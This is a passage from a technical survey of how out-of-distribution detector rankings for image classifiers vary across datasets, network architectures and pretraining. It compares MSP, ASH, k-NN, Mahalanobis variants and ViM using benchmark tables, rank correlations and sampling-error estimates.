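The new-class task also has the practical advantage that its labels don't depend on the classifier. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) defines the risk of OOD detection without reference to the classifier's answer, so the labels are the same for every network. In failure detection, a more accurate network makes fewer errors, which may be harder to detect, so its detector can look worse. AURC accounts for this by including accuracy, but a good AURC may then reflect a good classifier with a mediocre detector.

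A system can also reject both new classes and likely errors. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, propose using a separate score and threshold for each. The system could then send a pickup truck to someone who decides whether to add a class, and a cat misclassified as a dog to someone who corrects the label.

To evaluate such a system, they look for the pair of thresholds with the best F1 score, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of ID images that the system accepts and answers correctly. Using two scores can never give a lower F1 than using one, because the search can set either threshold so low that it rejects nothing. The search also uses the OOD test images, which a real user would not have. Even with these advantages, adding an OOD score to MSP helped noticeably only on far-OOD data, and the gain on near-OOD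 data was marginal.

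## Whether rankings hold across datasets and architectures

The ranking of detectors changes with the data and the network, so even people who all want to detect new classes may need different detectors. This is hard to see from published papers. Zhang and colleagues charted the test settings of more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of ID and OOD datasets. A method's reported lead may therefore partly reflect which datasets its inventors picked.

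### An early warning

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. They trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with one standard procedure, and used no OOD images to tune the detectors. They then repeated the comparison with a tenth of the training images. The table shows the number of pairs on which one detector had a higher AUROC than another.

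| Comparison | All training images | A tenth of the training images |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats MSP | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats MSP | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

Tajwar and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently better than another, because none beat another in all 16 comparisons. That standard is strict, since a method that wins 14 of 16 is fairly consistent. Shrinking the training set had a more striking effect, reversing the order of ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance. They attribute this to the difficulty of estimating the covariance matrix. A ResNet-34 has 512 penultimate features, so the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, which must be estimated from only 5,000 images when training on a tenth of CIFAR-10.

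They also built two toy datasets of points in a plane to show that neither kind of detector is always better. In one, the OOD points lie far from both the training points and the line that separates the two classes. MSP is very high there, so its AUROC is 0%, while the distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 100%. In the other, the OOD points lie close to the line, where MSP is low, but a few stray members of the known classes lie near the OOD points. MSP has an AUROC of 100% on this dataset, and the distance has 32.5%. The stray points lower the distance's AUROC this much partly because the detector uses only the nearest training point.

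### One protocol for several datasets

OpenOOD v1.5 runs the same tests on every detector. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times for 100 epochs and averaged the results. For ImageNet-1k, they used a single pretrained ResNet-50 from the torchvision library.

Each detector uses whichever of several candidate settings gives the best AUROC on separate validation images. The OOD validation images are 1,000 from Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR and 1,763 from OpenImage-O for ImageNet, and their classes do not appear in the test data. This is fairer than tuning on the test images, as some earlier papers did, but it still assumes that the user has some OOD images. Tuning may also favour near-OOD detection on CIFAR and far-OOD detection on ImageNet, because the OOD validation images come from the same sources as some of the test images in those categories.

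These are the average AUROCs:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-1k near | ImageNet-1k far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 80.6% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 92.2% | 80.2% | 82.9% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
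| k-NN | 90.6% | 93.0% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ViM | 88.7% | 93.5% | 75.0% | 81.7% | 72.1% | 92.7% |

ASH ranked last of the six on CIFAR-10 and first on ImageNet-1k, for both near-OOD and far-OOD images. In the full list of post-hoc detectors, it ranked 16th of 20 on CIFAR-10's near-OOD images and first of 19 on ImageNet-1k's, while k-NN fell from first on CIFAR-10 to 15th on ImageNet-1k.

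MSP, k-NN and the relative Mahalanobis distance are essentially tied on CIFAR-100's near-OOD images. They are within 0.12 points of one another, and their standard deviations over the three training runs are between 0.11 and 0.15. By contrast, k-NN leads ASH by 15 points on CIFAR-10's near-OOD images, where their standard deviations are 0.2 and 1.0.

The relative Mahalanobis distance comes closest to beating MSP in every column, with a higher AUROC in five of the six and a tie in the other. But on ImageNet-200, its AUROC was 0.8 points below MSP's on near-OOD images and 2.1 points below on far-OOD images.

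The plain Mahalanobis distance did worse than MSP in every column, but a version that changes the pixels slightly before computing the distance beat MSP on 14 of Tajwar and colleagues' 16 pairs, most of which also involved CIFAR classifiers or CIFAR images. The pixel changes could explain the disagreement, as could the two papers' different networks and mostly different OOD data.

The near-OOD results for ImageNet-1k are also less reliable, because one of the two datasets behind them, SSB-hard, contains many images of known classes.

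### Why ASH does badly on CIFAR-10

Moving from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-1k in OpenOOD changes the dataset, image size, network and training recipe at once. ImageNet-200 helps to separate these effects, because Zhang and colleagues trained its ResNet-18 with almost the same recipe as the CIFAR networks. ASH does not need a ResNet-50 to do well, since with this ResNet-18 it had the best far-OOD AUROC of all 20 post-hoc detectors, at 93.9%. Its near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-200 was 82.4%, about a point below that of MSP.

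ASH beat the energy score on CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet-101, so the dataset alone can't explain why ASH fails there with a ResNet-18. The failure seems to come from the combination of CIFAR-10 and the ResNet-18, where OOD images have flatter features than ID images.

The choice of ASH variant also matters. OpenOOD lists only one result for ASH, but Guglielmo and Masana tested all three variants on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with the same OOD datasets. ASH-B averaged 75.4% on near-OOD images and 78.6% on far-OOD images, almost exactly OpenOOD's figures for ASH, so OpenOOD evidently used that variant. On near-OOD images, ASH-S averaged 80.3% and ASH-P 87.0%. ASH-P, the mildest variant, was still below k-NN's 90.6% and slightly below the 88.0% that Zhang and colleagues report for MSP, but OpenOOD's table alone makes ASH look much worse on CIFAR-10 than this variant is.

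Tuning can't rescue ASH-B here, because it changes the features even without pruning.

### Changing the known images

The ranking can also change when only the ID test images change. Zhang and colleagues use the term full-spectrum detection for tests in which the ID set includes corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes as well as the usual photographs.

On ImageNet-1k, most detectors' AUROC on near-OOD images was more than 10 points lower in the full-spectrum test than in the standard test. MSP dropped from 76.0% to 60.8%. GradNorm, which scores an image by the size of a gradient computed from its softmax output, dropped from 73.0% to 62.7%, so it ranked above MSP in the full-spectrum test.

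GradNorm's ranking on ordinary images varies even more than ASH's. Its AUROC was 54.9%, close to chance, on CIFAR-10's near-OOD images, but 90.3% on ImageNet-1k's far-OOD images, where it outperformed MSP, k-NN and the energy score.

### From one architecture to another

On ImageNet-1k, Zhang and colleagues also tested two transformers, a ViT-B/16 and a Swin-T, which classify about 81% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76% for the ResNet-50. They expected the transformers to detect OOD images better, because more accurate classifiers often do, but found no clear improvement. ASH and ReAct, the two best detectors on the ResNet-50, did much worse on the transformers, while the relative Mahalanobis distance performed much better on them than on the ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues suspect the transformers brought no clear improvement because most post-hoc detectors were designed for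 convolutional networks.

Rankings sometimes hold across architectures. When Mondal and colleagues tuned detectors using held-out ImageNet classes, ASH ranked above ReAct, and ReAct above k-NN, on both a ResNet-50 (average AUROCs of 88.5%, 86.7% and 82.5%) and a MobileNetV2 (84.7%, 81.4% and 71.1%). Both are convolutional networks with non-negative features, so switching between them is a much smaller change than moving to a transformer. Even so, on Textures alone, k-NN was slightly ahead of ASH on the ResNet-50 and two points behind it on the MobileNetV2.

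Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that whether the ranking holds across architectures depends on the task. For detecting misclassified images, probability-based scores such as MSP were best on both convolutional networks and vision transformers. For detecting images far from the training data, NNGuide and fDBD were among the best on convolutional networks, while GradNorm and a detector that reconstructs the features did consistently well on transformers. The architecture therefore matters less when choosing a score mainly to catch the classifier's errors.

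One response is to look for a detector that does well on average. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) averages results over a ViT-B/16, a ResNet-50 and a Swin-T, and reports the best average for its own method. According to the paper, other detectors may be better on a particular network, but their gains do not consistently carry over to the other two. Someone who has already chosen a network needs the results for that network, so the average is mainly useful to people who have not yet chosen one.

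### Eight networks on Fi-ImageNet-1k

In an unusually complete comparison, Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on eight networks, using the mislabelled ImageNet photographs in Fi-ImageNet-1k as OOD data.

The annotation started with 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators examined each image independently, using a description from GPT-5.4, a reverse image search, the original label, and two lists of similar or often confused ImageNet classes. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and the image received a verdict only if all three agreed.

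| Verdict | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a nameable class outside ImageNet-1k | 655 | 25.2% |
| Shows a known class after all | 962 | 37.0% |
| Ambiguous | 980 | 37.7% |

The dataset contains only the 655 images, which cover 522 concepts. More than half show something very close to their original label, such as a tayra labelled as a weasel. Others are more loosely related to it, such as a cloudy sky labelled as wool. The ID test set is the rest of the validation images, without the ambiguous ones.

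The table gives AUROCs for six of the detectors. Relative Mahalanobis++ is the relative Mahalanobis distance computed on normalised features. The second column lists each network's training before ImageNet-1k. For the two DINO networks, Rozumnyi and colleagues trained only a new last layer on ImageNet-1k.

| Network | Earlier training | MSP | ASH-S | k-NN | Mahalanobis++ | Relative Mahalanobis++ | ViM |
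|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 71.8% | 70.4% | 54.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 71.4% |
| SwinV2-B | ImageNet-21k labels | 71.7% | 62.3% | 66.3% | 77.0% | 77.9% | 74.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21k labels | 73.7% | 55.7% | 71.6% | 79.9% | 80.3% | 76.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k labels | 75.5% | 56.0% | 69.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% | 79.5% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | without labels, then ImageNet-21k labels | 73.5% | 66.9% | 76.9% | 83.1% | 82.7% | 80.2% |
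| EVA02-L | without labels, then ImageNet-21k labels | 74.4% | 65.4% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 84.2% | 81.9% |
| DINOv2-g | without labels | 75.7% | 47.6% | 67.2% | 74.1% | 75.4% | 77.4% |
| DINOv3-7B | without labels | 75.3% | 52.1% | 73.7% | 76.3% | 80.6% | 79.4% |

ASH-S has an AUROC of 70.4% on the ResNet-50, close to MSP, but only 47.6% on DINOv2-g, slightly worse than chance. It is the worst of the six methods on every network except the ResNet-50. These networks include the convolutional ConvNeXt-B and ConvNeXtV2-L, whose features can be negative.

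k-NN has the opposite pattern. It is by far the worst of the six on the ResNet-50, but beats MSP on ConvNeXtV2-L and EVA02-L. MSP varies least, staying between 71.7% and 75.7% on all eight networks. That makes it predictable but not good, as ViM beats it on every network except the ResNet-50, where the two are almost equal. Relative Mahalanobis++ beats MSP on every network except DINOv2-g, where it is 0.3 points behind.

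The lowest FPR95, 64.4%, came from relative Mahalanobis++ on DINOv3-7B, while the best detector on the ResNet-50 had 80.2%. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 22 more classifiers, and none had an FPR95 below 64.4%. A version of the Mahalanobis distance had the lowest FPR95 on 24 of the 30 classifiers, so the top method is fairly stable on this dataset, although the order of the other methods is not.

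They also tested vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with class names. With only the 1,000 known class names, the two best models, one of which was SigLIP2-g, had an FPR95 of 71.8%. Adding names of similar-looking classes suggested by GPT-5.4 lowered SigLIP2-g's FPR95 to 51.3%, and adding the correct names of the OOD concepts lowered it to 6.0%. The model's features therefore do distinguish most of these images from the known classes, and the difficulty is knowing which new classes to expect.

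### Measuring how much the order changes

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For n detectors without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a detector's two ranks.

The calculation for ResNet-50 and DINOv2-g ranks the six detectors by FPR95, which produces no ties. Rank 1 is the lowest FPR95.

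| Detector | FPR95, ResNet-50 | Rank | FPR95, DINOv2-g | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 80.2% | 1 | 69.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 82.3% | 2 | 70.1% | 3 | 1 |
| MSP | 85.8% | 3 | 79.1% | 5 | 4 |
| ASH-S | 86.4% | 4 | 96.3% | 6 | 4 |
| ViM | 87.0% | 5 | 68.7% | 1 | 16 |
| k-NN | 91.5% | 6 | 76.0% | 4 | 4 |

The last column adds up to 30, and n × (n² − 1) is 6 × 35, or 210. So ρ = 1 − (6 × 30)/210, or about 0.14, which means the two rankings hardly agree.

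But ρ is sensitive to small changes in the results. More than half of the sum of squared rank differences comes from ViM, which ranks fifth on the ResNet-50 and first on DINOv2-g. On the ResNet-50, ViM and MSP differ by only 1.2 points, or about eight of the 655 images. If ViM had accepted slightly fewer images and ranked third, the sum would be 12 and ρ would be 0.66. Ranking the same detectors by AUROC instead of FPR95 gives a ρ of 0.67.

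With only six detectors, unrelated rankings also often correlate fairly strongly by chance. Chance alone would produce a correlation of about 0.89 or stronger, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. The choice of detectors also affects the correlation, because two of the six are closely related and their similar ranks count twice. Six detectors are enough to show large individual changes, such as the collapse of ASH-S, but not to measure how well the two networks' rankings agree overall.

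The full set of 21 detectors gives a steadier answer. For the ResNet-50 and DINOv2-g, the correlation is 0.27 by FPR95 and 0.38 by AUROC, so the two measures no longer differ much. Here are the AUROC correlations for three pairs of networks:

| Networks | Rank correlation over 21 detectors |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and ConvNeXtV2-L | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50 and DINOv2-g | 0.38 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L and EVA02-L | 0.95 |

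Detector rankings are almost unrelated between ResNet-50 and ConvNeXtV2-L, which are both convolutional, but almost identical between ConvNeXtV2-L and EVA02-L, which is a transformer. ConvNeXtV2-L and EVA02-L are both large and accurate, and they had similar pretraining. Three pairs of models can't establish which of these similarities matters, but they do show that whether a model is convolutional or a transformer is a poor guide to whether a ranking will carry over.

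### Differences within sampling error

A ranking can also change because the test set is small. If a detector's true FPR95 is p, the standard error of an estimate from n images is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For p = 0.65 and n = 655, that is about 1.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 3.7 points either way.

This is larger than most of the gaps at the top of the ranking. On each of the eight networks, the two best detectors are at most 2.8 points apart. The overall winner (64.4%) accepted only about four fewer images than the best detector on EVA02-L (65.0%). When two detectors are tested on the same images, their errors partly cancel out, so the difference can be less uncertain than the separate intervals suggest, but a gap of four images is still too small a basis for choosing between them.

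The drop in ASH-S's performance relative to MSP is far outside this range. On the ResNet-50, ASH-S accepted 0.6 percentage points more of the OOD images than MSP did (again about four images). On DINOv2-g, it accepted 17.2 percentage points more (about 113 images).

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested how well 655 images preserve a whole ranking by drawing 1,000 random samples of that size from each of 14 other OOD datasets and ranking all 21 detectors on every sample. On average, the sample rankings correlated at 0.95 or higher with the ranking from the full dataset. Sampling error this small can't explain correlations of 0.16 or 0.38 between networks.

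Rozumnyi and colleagues used one trained copy of each network, so their results do not show how much retraining would change the rankings. OpenOOD's three runs give some idea for CIFAR-10, where the standard deviation of the near-OOD AUROC was 0.2 points for k-NN, 1.0 for ASH and 2.4 for the plain Mahalanobis distance.

### Architecture and earlier training

The eight networks differ in architecture, size and pretraining all at once, as in most such comparisons. The ResNet-50 is the only one trained only on ImageNet-1k, and it is also the smallest and least accurate. Its unusual ranking could come from any of these differences.

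Han, He and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, avoided this problem by training every network from scratch with the same recipe. They used images of plankton and other particles from Daya Bay in China. They treated 54 of the 92 categories as known, 26 less important kinds of plankton as near-OOD, and 12 others, such as bubbles and body fragments, as far-OOD. They also used general image datasets such as CIFAR-10 and Textures as far-OOD.

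One study tested 22 detectors on nine networks (four ResNets, three DenseNets, an SE-ResNeXt-50 and a vision transformer), each trained three times. The performance of ASH and ReAct depended strongly on the network, while that of k-NN, fDBD and ViM varied less. None of the networks was pretrained, so differences in pretraining can't be the cause, and architecture itself must affect at least some detectors.

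Han and colleagues ranked ViM first overall, and it did especially well on far-OOD images. On OpenOOD's ImageNet-1k benchmark, however, ViM scored below MSP on near-OOD images. The final ranking by Han and colleagues uses each detector's result on whichever of the nine networks suited it best. This favours detectors whose results vary a lot between networks, because they gain the most from picking the best of nine. Someone who has already trained a network will probably get worse results from these detectors than the ranking suggests.

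Other tests keep the architecture the same and change the pretraining. Seven of the architectures that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested came in two versions, one trained only on ImageNet-1k and one first trained on the labels of ImageNet-21k. The best detector had a lower FPR95 on the second version in all seven cases, by 4.7 points on average. The reduction ranged from 1.3 points for a DeiT3-B to 10.7 points for a ViT-B/16. In three cases, a different detector was best on the second version.

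Zhang and colleagues compared three classifiers with a ViT-Base backbone: one trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet-1k, one that added a new last layer to DINOv2, and CLIP, a vision-language model, used without further training. The DINOv2 classifier was clearly better than the ordinary one in every test, with both MSP and maximum logit. CLIP was much better than the ordinary classifier on far-OOD images, but its results on near-OOD images were mixed. How the backbone was trained can therefore change both how well a given detector works and which kinds of OOD image it detects.

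Methods can rank differently on two networks with the same architecture. Rozumnyi and colleagues and OpenOOD both tested a ResNet-50, but the two networks came from different libraries and had different training recipes. ReAct lowered the energy score's AUROC from 71.5% to 54.5% on Rozumnyi and colleagues' network, while in OpenOOD it improved on the energy score for both near-OOD and far-OOD images. The OOD data also differed, so the recipe may not be the only cause. Weights matter even within one library. Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that newer torchvision models classify ImageNet more accurately than older ones but are significantly worse at OOD detection.
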